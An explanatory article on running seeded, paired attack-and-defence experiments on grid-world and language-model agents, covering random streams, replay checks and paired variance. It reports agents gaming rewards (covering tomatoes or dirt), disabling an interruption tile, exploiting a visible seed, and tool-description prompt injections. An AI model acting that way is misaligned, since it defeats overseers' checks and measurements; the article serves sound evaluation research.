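# Seeded, paired safety experiments on grid-world agents, and what few seeds can show

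## Grid worlds, seeds and the comparison to be made

A grid-world safety experiment puts an agent, which is a simple program, into a small simulated world of square cells and gives it a task, usually to reach a goal. The experimenter runs the agent with and without an attack, and with and without a defence, and counts how often the attack works, how often the defence raises a false alarm, and how often the agent finishes its task. Such experiments take little computing, and fixing the random numbers makes them repeatable. They tend to be small, with a few dozen runs per setting and sometimes only three. Statistics can give exact answers about how much anyone can conclude from samples of this size.

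### Grid worlds and their use in safety research

A grid world is a board of cells on which the agent occupies one cell at a time. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) defines it minimally, as a square of n by n cells with a pair of coordinates for the agent's position. Most versions add walls, objects and a goal, whose arrangement is called the layout. At each step the agent moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stays put if a wall blocks the way. An episode is one run of the agent from the start state to the end of the task or the time limit.

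Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned this toy into a set of safety tests. They built nine environments of at most 10 by 10 cells, with episodes of at most 100 steps, and gave each environment two scoring rules. The agent sees the reward function and learns from it. The performance function is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer wants, which is the task done safely. When the two functions differ, Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something that matters. When the functions are the same, the agent is rewarded for doing what the designer wants but has to manage it under bad conditions, which they call a robustness problem.

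In the tomato-watering environment, reward and performance can differ widely. The agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can water the plants or step into a cell that puts a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered while the real ones keep drying out. The performance function counts only the plants that really have water. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to use the bucket, earning high reward but performing poorly.

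Another of the nine is about shutdown. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes an agent whose short route to the goal crosses a tile that, half of the time, freezes it until the episode ends. The agent can disable the tile by pressing a button elsewhere, but this makes its route longer. The designers want the agent to take the short route and accept the risk. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took the short route without pressing it.

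The environment that most resembles an attack is "friend or foe", in which the agent chooses between two boxes, one holding a reward. In one of the three rooms, a foe predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. A predictable agent loses there, so the sensible policy is to choose at random.

Leike and colleagues use grid worlds because they make the learning problem very simple and limit confounding factors in the experiment. They also treat the suite as a minimal check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a board of a hundred cells is unlikely to behave well in a harder environment. They acknowledge that a test suite can show that a problem is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A defence that passes in a grid world may therefore still fail elsewhere.

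Researchers still used these worlds in 2026. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 by 5 board with four dirty cells, a bin and a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and both have the same effect on the sensor reading. An agent trained on the sensor reading alone scored 23 out of a maximum of about 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. With a penalty for covering dirt and for leaving it undelivered, the agent reached the same sensor score and made two of the four deliveries. Osei trained and tested on a single fixed layout and claims the result for that layout only.

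*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests language models as the agents in five of the 2017 environments, with three seeds per setting. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts all nine environments to text for the same purpose. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses MiniGrid, a library of ready-made grid worlds, to compare agents trained on the same seeds with and without an action that tampers with their own reward.

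### Four configurations and three measurements

An attack here is a deliberate change to the agent's surroundings, inputs or memory that pushes it towards an outcome its operator does not want. A defence is whatever the operator adds to prevent that outcome, such as a filter, a monitor that stops the agent, or a different way of training it. A configuration is one combination of attack setting and defence setting. If each can be either off or on, there are four configurations.

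| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack off** | How often the agent completes its task when nothing interferes | How often the defence raises a false alarm, and what it costs in completed tasks |
| **Attack on** | How often the attack works against an unprotected agent | How often the attack still works |

Experimenters sometimes skip a cell to save time. If they don't run the attack against the unprotected agent, a low attack success rate under the defence may only mean that the attack was weak. If they don't run the unprotected agent without an attack, a low task completion rate could be due to the defence or to a hard task.

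*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports all four cells of the comparison for four agents that find their way around one another on an 8 by 8 grid. It covers 21 attack settings, which distort what the agents observe, with 30 episodes for each. Agents with ordinary training succeeded in 95.8% of cases without an attack and in 2.5% under the worst attack. Agents that had met attacks during training succeeded in 96.7% and 59.2%, so the defence gave a lot of protection with no visible loss of performance when there was no attack. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) applies the same layout outside grid worlds, to game-playing agents with a hidden backdoor, a trigger pattern that makes the agent misbehave. For one square trigger, the defence raised the average score from 0.033 to 0.950 when the trigger was present and left it at 1.000 when it was not.

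Three quantities summarise the four cells.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attack reaches its goal. This differs from the share in which the defence raises an alarm. *AgentShield* (2026), on a detector for language-model agents that use software tools, distinguishes the two. It counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as wiring money to the wrong account, but the detector can correctly raise an alarm over an attempt that fails.

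The false-positive rate is the share of clean episodes (those with no attack) in which the defence raises an alarm or intervenes. To measure it, the AgentShield evaluation included 485 runs with the detector on and no attack, made up of 97 ordinary tasks run five times each.

Task success is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the job its operator gave it. Safety experiments need to measure it because a defence that halted the agent on the first step of every episode would reduce the success rate of most attacks to zero. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity work, reports a less extreme case. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. The two guards would have looked almost equal if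 only attacks had been counted. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also reports attack success alongside accuracy on unattacked queries and the rate at which the defence wrongly rejects entries.

### Seeds, and four words from statistics

All three quantities vary from one episode to the next because parts of each episode are random. The program may randomly choose the layout, the agent's moves, or the moment at which an attack strikes. It makes these choices with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of values that look random. The same program with the same seed produces the same values, so anyone can repeat the episode.

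The seed controls different things in different experiments. An evaluation seed fixes the randomness of a test episode, and a training seed fixes the randomness of a whole learning run. In *StructRL* (2026), which uses MiniGrid, the seed determines the layout, which stays the same for every episode of a run. Leike and colleagues used 20 training seeds for each algorithm but dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable and the bad runs made the results noisy. Their published curves therefore average 15 runs. Dropping runs is understandable if the aim is to illustrate typical behaviour, but estimating how often training goes wrong requires the runs they removed.

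Experimenters often reserve a block of seeds for each purpose and call the first number in the block the seed base. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another MiniGrid study, starts its layout seeds at 2,000,000 and its action seeds at 7,000,003. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) never uses the same seed for two purposes.

After the episodes, the experimenter compares two shares, such as attack success with and without the defence, and judges whether the difference could be due to chance. People often misunderstand the statistical terms used for this. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including trained researchers and instructors. The definitions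 below follow Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

The **p-value** is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the defence made no difference. A small p-value means the data would be surprising under that assumption, and researchers customarily call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the defence makes no difference, because the calculation already assumes that. The calculation also depends on the analysis's other assumptions, including that nobody ran several tests and picked the best-looking one.

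A **confidence interval** is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval contains the sizes that a test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Over many valid experiments, about 95% of the intervals produced this way contain the true value, but any single interval either contains it or doesn't. For small experiments, the interval is usually more informative than the p-value because its width shows how uncertain the estimate is.

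**Power** is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. A test with low power will often miss a real effect. Even with 80% power, if two teams each test a defence that works, both get a significant result only 64% of the time. Only one team does 32% of the time, which readers may mistake for a contradiction between the studies.

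The fourth term, **false positive**, has two meanings in this kind of experiment. A defence produces a false positive when it raises an alarm in an episode with no attack. A statistical test produces one when it returns a significant result although there is no effect. From here on, "false alarm" means the defence's error, "false finding" means the test's error, and "false-positive rate" always refers to the defence. Both errors can occur in one experiment, for instance when a test wrongly indicates that one defence raises fewer false alarms than another.

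Even for the defence alone, the false-positive rate depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. Gallego counts spurious warnings per harmless step, whereas the rate used here is calculated per episode. The two can differ greatly. A detector that errs independently on 1% of steps will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of clean 100-step episodes.

The rates of both mistakes are easy to misread in the same way. A defence's false-positive rate is the share of attack-free episodes in which it raises an alarm, not the share of its alarms that are wrong. If the rate is 5% and 10 of 1,000 episodes contain an attack, the defence raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 true ones, so most of its alarms are wrong. Similarly, the 0.05 significance level is the probability of a significant result when there is no real effect, not the share of significant findings that are false.

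### An invented example with ten seeds

The following experiment is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. An agent in a 5-by-5 grid follows a signpost to a goal. The attack corrupts the signpost so that it points to a wrong cell, and succeeds if the agent ends up there. The defence monitors the agent and halts it if its behaviour looks suspicious. The agent follows a fixed program and doesn't learn, so all the seeds are evaluation seeds.

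The attacked episodes use a seed base of 1000. The experimenter runs seeds 1000 to 1009 with the defence off, then runs the same ten seeds with the defence on.

| Seed | Attack succeeds, defence off | Attack succeeds, defence on |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | yes | yes |
| 1001 | yes | yes |
| 1002 | yes | yes |
| 1003 | yes | no |
| 1004 | yes | no |
| 1005 | yes | no |
| 1006 | yes | no |
| 1007 | yes | no |
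| 1008 | no | no |
| 1009 | no | no |
| **Total** | **8 of 10** | **3 of 10** |

The experimenter runs 20 clean episodes from seed base 5000 (seeds 5000 to 5019), with the signpost intact and the defence on. The defence raises no alarm in any of them, and because all it can do is halt the agent, it did not change these episodes.

With a defence in place, an attack's success rate fell from 80% to 30%, and there were no false positives in twenty episodes. These results leave open whether a defence with no real effect could have produced the same table by luck, and whether false alarms are rare or twenty episodes were too few to catch one.

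## What a seed fixes, and what a fixed seed hides

In the invented experiment, the attack succeeded on seed 1003 with the defence off and failed with it on. Crediting the defence assumes that both episodes took place in the same world, with the same walls, start cell and moment of attack, but using the same seed does not guarantee this.

### A seeded episode, draw by draw

A pseudorandom generator holds a block of bits, called its state, and the seed sets the initial state. Each time the program draws a random number, the generator computes it from the state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The seed therefore fixes the sequence of values, and the order of the program's draws determines what each value is used for.

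Suppose the program in the invented experiment starts an episode by drawing a random layout of walls, signpost and goal on the 25 cells. It then draws the agent's start cell and the step at which the attack corrupts the signpost. The remaining draws come step by step. The agent uses one to choose between equally good moves, and another determines whether it slips, which makes one move in ten fail.

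All of this happens within one test episode, so 1003 is an evaluation seed. A training seed controls much more. It sets the initial weights of the agent's network, the agent's random exploratory moves, and the order in which it revisits its experience. A different exploratory move produces different experience, which produces different weights and then different moves, so two training runs that differ in a single early random draw can end with quite different agents.

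An experimenter with a learning agent needs a training seed and an evaluation seed, and should keep them in separate variables. Running one trained agent on fifty evaluation seeds shows how that agent does in fifty episodes, but not what a second training run would have produced. If one number sets both seeds, the experimenter can't tell whether a difference between seed 3 and seed 4 comes from the agent or from the test.

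### How one shared stream loses alignment

The simplest program uses one random number generator for everything. Here the defence draws a number at each step to decide whether to make a spot check.

```
rng    = Generator(seed)
layout = draw_layout(rng)
start  = draw_cell(rng)
strike = draw_step(rng)            # when the attack corrupts the signpost
for step in 1..100:
    if defence_on and rng.random() < 0.5:
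        inspect_agent()            # spot check
    move  = agent_choice(rng)      # one draw
    slips = rng.random() < 0.1     # does the move fail?
```

Suppose the next six values after the set-up are 0.71, 0.04, 0.38, 0.92, 0.07 and 0.55.

| Value | Use with the defence off | Use with the defence on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Step 1: agent's choice | Step 1: spot check (none) |
| 0.04 | Step 1: the agent slips | Step 1: agent's choice |
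| 0.38 | Step 2: agent's choice | Step 1: no slip |
| 0.92 | Step 2: no slip | Step 2: spot check (none) |
| 0.07 | Step 3: agent's choice | Step 2: agent's choice |
| 0.55 | Step 3: no slip | Step 2: no slip |

The defence inspects nothing in these steps, since 0.71 and 0.92 are both above 0.5. But the agent slips on its first move only when the defence is off, and every later draw has shifted too. One extra draw is enough to cause this, and if the defence takes it before the program draws the layout, the walls will also differ.

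The two attack success rates are still fair estimates, because each configuration is tested on a random sample of worlds. The experimenter loses the row-by-row comparison and the extra precision that shared seeds can bring. The fault is easy to miss because each configuration on its own gives the same results when rerun.

### One stream per component

The remedy is to give each component its own random number generator, seeded from the episode's seed and the component's name. The defence can then draw more or fewer numbers without changing the floor.

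```
def stream(seed, name):
    return Generator(SeedSequence([seed, stable_hash(name)]))

layout_rng  = stream(seed, "layout")
start_rng   = stream(seed, "start")
attack_rng  = stream(seed, "attack")
floor_rng   = stream(seed, "floor")
agent_rng   = stream(seed, "agent")
defence_rng = stream(seed, "defence")
```

SeedSequence is part of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. According to NumPy's *Parallel random number generation*, it hashes the seed (scrambles it by a fixed rule) so that even a poor seed almost certainly gives a good initial state. Without scrambling, some generators would start in similar states from seeds such as 1000 and 1001, which differ in a single bit. SeedSequence can also spawn child seeds whose streams are independent with very high probability. *Parallel Random Number Generation*, the documentation for a separate package called randomgen, includes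 an example that creates 8,196 streams from one seed. It warns that some generators can produce hard-to-detect correlations when there are many streams. Six streams per episode are unlikely to cause trouble.

Spawned children come in numbered order, so if someone later adds a component at the front of the program, every component after it receives a different stream and old results no longer repeat. Deriving streams from names avoids this, as long as `stable_hash` is a function such as SHA-256, which gives the same output for a given name on every run and machine. Python's built-in `hash` is unsuitable because, by default, its value for a given name changes each time Python starts.

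In JAX, a numerical library common in machine learning, the program passes a key to each random function instead of relying on hidden generator state. The same key always gives the same value. To get new values, the program splits the key into several or folds a number into it, so it can make a separate key for, say, the floor at step 7.

Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement-learning environments, takes the seed when an episode starts, as in `reset(seed=1003)`. If the next reset has no seed, the environment keeps using the same random number generator, so the second layout depends on how many numbers the first episode drew. A defence that halts the first episode early can then change the second layout. The experimenter should pass a seed at every reset and seed the agent and the defence separately, since the reset seeds only the environment.

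Even with separate streams, paired runs can stop using the same draws at the same steps. If the program draws a slip only when the agent moves, an agent that waits for one step is one draw behind from then on. Drawing a slip at every step, needed or not, prevents this. The slip at step 7 will still happen in a different cell once the defence has changed the agent's path, but that difference is part of the defence's effect.

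An easy test of alignment is to run the defence in a silent mode, where it monitors the agent and makes its random draws but cannot intervene. On every seed, the agent's actions should then match those with the defence off.

### What the seed does not control

A seed governs only the numbers that the program requests from its generators. Other things can change an episode too.

Python randomises the hashes of text strings each time it starts, to protect against a type of denial-of-service attack, and the order in which a program goes through a set of strings depends on those hashes. If a grid world keeps its objects in a set containing "key", "door" and "signpost", and uses a seeded draw to pick the second one, it may pick the door in one run and the key in the next, even with the same seed. Setting the variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed number before the program starts makes the order repeatable.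 Sets of integer coordinates don't have this problem, because Python doesn't randomise the hashes of integers.

Library versions matter because developers improve their algorithms. NumPy makes no promise that its current generators will return the same values after an update.

Hardware affects both random numbers and ordinary arithmetic. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, can return different random numbers for the same seed on different graphics processors. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Processors that add in different orders can get results that differ in the last digit. This is usually harmless, but if an agent values two moves almost equally, that difference can determine which one it takes.

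When several processes run episodes in parallel and share a random number generator, the values each episode gets depend on which process draws first, and that can change with timing. Seeding every episode separately solves this for testing, but not for a learning agent that updates its weights whenever a process finishes, because the order of those updates still depends on timing.

Models on someone else's server are the hardest to control. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeated identical security tests on two Gemini models through Google's production service. The attack's success or failure changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Running one's own server helps but isn't always enough. In one control test, two copies of a server with the same settings and seed disagreed on 116 of 397 cases. Bounite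 and Iklassov suspect that the copies rounded differently, but they did not isolate the cause.

### The replay check and what to record

An experimenter can find most of these problems by running an episode twice and comparing the action logs.

```
log_a = run_in_new_process(config, seed=1003)
log_b = run_in_new_process(config, seed=1003)
if log_a != log_b:
    report the first step at which they differ
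```

The two runs need separate processes. Python sets its string hashing once per process, so two runs in the same process would match and the problem would go unnoticed. The comparison should cover every action as well as the final result, because an attack can succeed in both runs through different actions. If the log also records how many random numbers each component has drawn, the first mismatch usually shows which component caused the difference. Each configuration needs its own check, because a fault in the defence's code appears only when the defence is on.

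When a remote model makes an exact replay impossible, an experimenter can still hold the rest of the world fixed. In *ERRAND*, a study of how agents keep their stored knowledge up to date, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) recorded a fingerprint at the start of each run, covering the code, the table of tasks, the schedule of changes in the simulated world, and the seed. They compared only runs with matching fingerprints. They acknowledge that their language model's sampling remained random, so a rerun reproduces the world but not the individual results. They therefore base their claims on differences across several seeds, never on a single run.

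For a grid-world experiment, the record should contain:

- every seed, its purpose, and the rule that turns seeds and names into streams
- the hash seed
- the exact version of the experiment's code and settings
- the versions of Python and of every library
- the processor, the graphics card and the number of parallel processes
- for a trained agent, the training seed and a checksum of the weights
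- for a remote model, its full version name, the date, and how often an identical rerun gave a different result
- the action logs, including those of crashed episodes, and the rule for scoring a crash

The agent should not be able to read this record during the run. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an agent exploited a visible seed in a test they constructed.

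### A constant seed in the CAGE Challenge

An experiment can pass the replay check and still depend heavily on the chosen seed. An early case comes from the CAGE Challenge, a public competition for programs that defend a simulated computer network. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six defenders in its second edition, and the best took second place (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). Scores are zero for a perfect defence and negative otherwise.

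In Wolk and colleagues' own tests of 1,000 episodes, scores varied so much that most of the defenders' ranges overlapped. The team attributed this to the seed, which affects how the simulated attacker proceeds and so how well decoys work against it. The organisers held the evaluation seed constant, and the reported variation was much smaller, with 95% intervals ranging from ±0.59 points for the best of the six defenders to ±1.63 for the worst.

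The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the team reported its own spread as standard deviations, which measure how much single episodes vary, while a confidence interval measures the uncertainty of an average. With 1,000 independent episodes, the interval extends only about a sixteenth of a standard deviation to each side, so some of the narrowing would have appeared with any choice of seeds. But an interval from one constant seed describes only repeated runs under that seed, and a reader who takes it as a measure of the defender's general reliability will be overconfident.

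The competition's ranking may still have been sound. Wolk and colleagues say that their defenders' relative performance stayed roughly the same across seeds, though they call this anecdotal. But the entries in third, fourth and fifth place scored −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46, which are too close to separate even with the narrowest of the intervals.

Seeds vary only what the program draws at random. The competition's network was fixed, so more seeds would not have shown how a defender performed on a different network. When the team swapped two servers, along with their operating systems, its best defender's total fell from −57.14 to −172.3.

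### The Agent Security Bench study

Bounite and Iklassov made the most detailed measurement of what a fixed seed can hide. They studied Agent Security Bench, which tests language models working as agents with software tools. In each of the 400 cases they used, the agent gets a task, two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

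Seven agents built on openly available models ran on a server set up to be deterministic, handling one request at a time and always choosing the most likely next piece of text. When rerun with the same hash seed on the same running server, every agent repeated its outcome in all 400 cases, so the benchmark would have passed any replay check.

Then they changed only the hash seed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most affected agent, an average of 14.2% of outcomes differed between two seeds, and at most 17.0% did. For the other six agents, the average was between 2.3% and 9.5%. Most of this change did not show in the attack success rate, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. Llama-3.1-8B's rate moved by at most 5 points across five seeds. For Gemma-3-27B, 7.0% of outcomes changed between two seeds while the rate stayed at exactly 8.2%.

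The cause was that the benchmark put the names of the agent's tools and the attacker's tool into a Python set and then turned the set into a list, so the hash seed determined where the attacker's tool appeared. Bounite and Iklassov compared outcomes for the same case under two seeds 20,770 times. In the 5,439 comparisons where the tools happened to be in the same order, the outcome never changed. It changed in 1,313 of the other 15,331. On another benchmark, whose tool lists have a fixed order, changing the seed changed none of 397 outcomes.

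Sorting the list is an easy way to fix its order, but it introduces a bias. A standard sort puts capital letters first, so the attackers' tools, whose names all start with a capital, come before the harmless tools, whose names are lower-case. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 48.2% of the time with the tools in sorted order and 29.5% with the order reversed, and both figures are exactly reproducible.

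Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a random key together with the case's name. This is the same idea as deriving a stream from a seed and a component name. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed from 0 to 1 no longer changed any of the seven agents' outcomes. Tool order still matters, and switching between two keys changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's outcomes. But the experimenter draws the order deliberately and can average over several. Across twelve keys, the attack success rate averaged 38.1%, between the rates for the two fixed orders.

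Separate shuffles also make the cases more independent. A hash seed rearranges every set in the program at once, so many cases can shift together. Across hash seeds, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times the variance expected from independent cases. With separate shuffles, it was 0.9 times. Treating 400 cases under one hash seed as 400 independent observations will therefore understate the uncertainty.

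This variation affects conclusions about defences. The benchmark's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 points with another. Both reductions are smaller than the 5-point difference that could occur between two undefended runs.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a worst-case test for such results. Changing the seed altered 59 of the undefended agent's 400 outcomes and 44 of the defended agent's. If all of those changes had moved the gap between the two rates in the same direction, it would have shifted by 103/400, or 25.8 points. A defence passes only if its effect exceeds this margin at both seeds. Of 18 combinations of agent and defence, five passed, including one where the defence made attacks more successful. The test is very strict. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence cut attack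 success by 18.5 and 16.0 points but failed because the margin was 21.0, even though that agent's undefended rate had varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

Passing doesn't show that an agent has become safer. Among the results that passed, the largest reduction in successful attacks was on Mistral-Nemo-12B, from a defence that wraps a warning around the task. In 69% of the attacks the defence stopped, the agent had not called any tools.

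Averaging over several keys is more sensitive, and Bounite and Iklassov tested this approach with effects of known size. They took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own key, and split them at random into two arms of six. In one arm they changed enough successful attacks to failures to lower the attack success rate by a chosen amount, then checked whether a statistical test detected the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of effect.

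| Planted effect | Found with six runs per arm | Found with one run per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% |

The six-run column comes from a test that compares the gap between the arms with the gaps from every other way of dividing the twelve runs into two groups of six. The one-run column comes from a paired test on the 400 cases. With no planted effect, the six-run test reported an effect in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the intended 5% false-positive rate. With four runs per arm, the same kind of test detected the 3-point effect only 65.0% of the time.

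These percentages are less reliable than 2,000 repetitions suggest, because every repetition divides the same twelve runs. Bounite and Iklassov say that the rates only illustrate power. A new set of twelve keys could give different figures, and "100%" doesn't imply certainty for another agent or benchmark. The comparison also sets twelve runs against two, so part of the gain comes from using six times as much computing.

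They then tested the sandwich defence again with eight new keys, using the same keys with and without the defence and fixing the analysis in advance. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was lower with the defence under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average. On Qwen3.5-9B, attack success was 0.3 points higher with the defence, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

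## Running every configuration on the same seeds

If each component has its own random stream, seed 1003 gives the same walls, start cell and slips whether the defence is on or off. The experimenter can subtract one outcome from the other on each seed and average the differences. This average is exactly the gap between the two attack success rates, so pairing does not change the estimate. It usually, though not always, reduces the estimate's uncertainty.

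### The variance of a paired difference

Let A be the outcome on a seed with the defence off, scored 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let B be the outcome on the same seed with the defence on, and let D = A − B. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean.

```
D − mean(D)  =  (A − mean(A)) − (B − mean(B))

Var(D)       =  Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var(average of D over n seeds)  =  [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n
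```

Squaring the first line and averaging gives the second. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two distances in the first line. It is positive when the attack tends to do well against the defended agent on the same seeds where it does well against the undefended one. The third line follows because the seeds are independent. If the two configurations used different seeds, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be [Var(A) + Var(B)]/n. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, which lies between −1 and 1.

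We can usually expect a positive correlation. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seed that puts the agent in a difficult start state. Two learning algorithms may both do badly from there, while the better one stays ahead. In the signpost world, a layout with the wrong cell right next to the start would help the attack in both configurations, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared luck.

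Sharing seeds helps only when estimating the difference between configurations. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017), in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, show that for two outcomes with equal variance, a positive correlation ρ multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − ρ and the variance of their average by 1 + ρ, compared with independent outcomes. An experimenter who wants the attack success rate averaged over both configurations would therefore get a more precise estimate from separate seeds.

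### Common random numbers and blocking

Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers, and it is almost as old as computer simulation. *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall, 1953) lists "correlation of samples" as one of three ways to get more precision from the same amount of computing.

Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, explain the advantage of reusing the same random draws with a casino owner who wants to know how a small change to the rules of a dice game would affect his revenue. It is better for him to apply both sets of rules to the same throws than to run a separate experiment for each, because he would then be subtracting two large, fluctuating numbers to find a small one.

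Their more serious example compares two strategies for a bombing campaign, with random numbers determining the weather, navigational errors and losses. Kahn and Mann warn that a single list of random numbers won't work, because the two simulated campaigns would soon get "out of step". If one strategy attacks more targets on the first strike, they suggest saving the extra numbers for a later strike, when the other strategy may need them.

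In laboratory and field experiments, the same idea is called blocking. An agricultural researcher divides a field into blocks of similar soil and grows every variety in every block, so that a fertile corner doesn't favour one variety. Barton and colleagues recount that Conway, Johnson and Maxwell made the connection in 1959, when they described identical random sequences as perhaps the limiting case of blocking. Two simulated episodes can start out identical, rather than merely similar like the plots in a block.

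AI researchers still use the formula. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training text-to-video systems, derives it for candidates that generate from the same random seeds and uses the differences between their scores as a training signal.

### The ten seeds, paired and unpaired

In the invented experiment, the attack succeeded on eight of ten seeds with the defence off and on three with it on. The standard error of the 50-point difference is the square root of its estimated variance. It indicates how much the measured difference would typically differ from the true one if the experimenter repeated the experiment with new seeds.

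The estimated variance of a single outcome is 0.178 with the defence off and 0.233 with it on (dividing by nine instead of ten because the mean comes from the same data). If the experimenter ignores the pairing, the standard error is √(0.411/10), or 0.203. The attack succeeded in both configurations on 30% of the seeds, compared with the 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% expected if the outcomes were independent. With the same correction, the 6-point difference gives a covariance of 0.067. Subtracting twice the covariance gives a paired standard error of √((0.411 − 0.133)/10), or 0.167.

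Suppose instead that, with the defence on, the attack fails on seed 1002 and succeeds on seed 1008, and everything else is unchanged.

| | Original outcomes | One success moved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in both configurations | 3 seeds | 2 seeds |
| Only with the defence off | 5 seeds | 6 seeds |
| Only with the defence on | 0 seeds | 1 seed |
| In neither | 2 seeds | 1 seed |
| Difference in attack success | 50 points | 50 points |
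| Correlation across seeds | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Standard error, ignoring the pairing | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Standard error, paired | 0.167 | 0.224 |

Both success rates are the same as before, so reporting only the rates would hide the change. The correlation is now negative, so the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error is the right one to report because the two configurations shared their seeds. Ignoring the pairing would understate the uncertainty here, whereas it overstated the uncertainty in the original table.

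Only the discordant pairs, the seeds on which the two configurations have different outcomes, matter to the comparison. Their number rose from five to seven, but the difference between the number favoring one configuration and the number favoring the other stayed at five. Kahn and Mann make a similar point about two reconnaissance devices. Weather in which both work or both fail contributes nothing to the comparison, so they recommend simulating only the weather in which exactly one works.

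The original pattern would arise if a single random draw per seed decided the outcome in both configurations. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a draw that decides whether a simulated person catches a disease, with and without a vaccine. A low draw means infection in either case, a high draw means no infection in either case, and a draw in between means infection only without the vaccine. If both scenarios use the same draw, the vaccine can never cause an infection. Suppose the draw for each signpost episode is between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds below 0.8 with the defence off and below 0.3 with it on. On average, the attack would succeed in both configurations on three seeds in ten, only with the defence off on five, and in neither on two.

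The moved success on seed 1008 doesn't fit this mechanism, and an experimenter who saw it should look for a bug. The defence can only halt the agent. With aligned streams, the two episodes are identical until the halt, so an attack that fails against the undefended agent should also fail against the defended one. A defence that steers the agent elsewhere could produce such a result without a bug.

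Yes-or-no outcomes also limit how much pairing can help. With success rates of 80% and 30%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, because at most 30% of seeds can succeed in both configurations. The original table is already at this maximum, and pairing divides the variance by only 1.5. With rates of 80% and 70%, the correlation could reach 0.76, and the variance could fall to about a quarter of its unpaired value. Pairing can help most with small effects, which are the hardest to detect. If the defence stops the attack on every seed, B never varies, so the covariance is zero and pairing doesn't reduce the variance.

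### Sharma's tax simulator

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain in a much larger simulation, a model economy in which a government learns to adjust taxes and 100 households learn how much to work and save. Sharma compared a version in which the government could also pay everyone a basic income with one in which it could not. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds (44 runs), and each seed controlled an entire learning run. Sharma repeated the comparison for three government objectives: raising GDP, lowering inequality, and a mixture of both. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

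For output and wealth inequality, the correlations across seeds ran from 0.68 to 0.99. The results for wealth inequality were as follows.

| Government's objective | Correlation | Change in wealth Gini | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, ignoring the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.681 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Mixture | 0.963 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
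| Lower inequality | 0.910 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |

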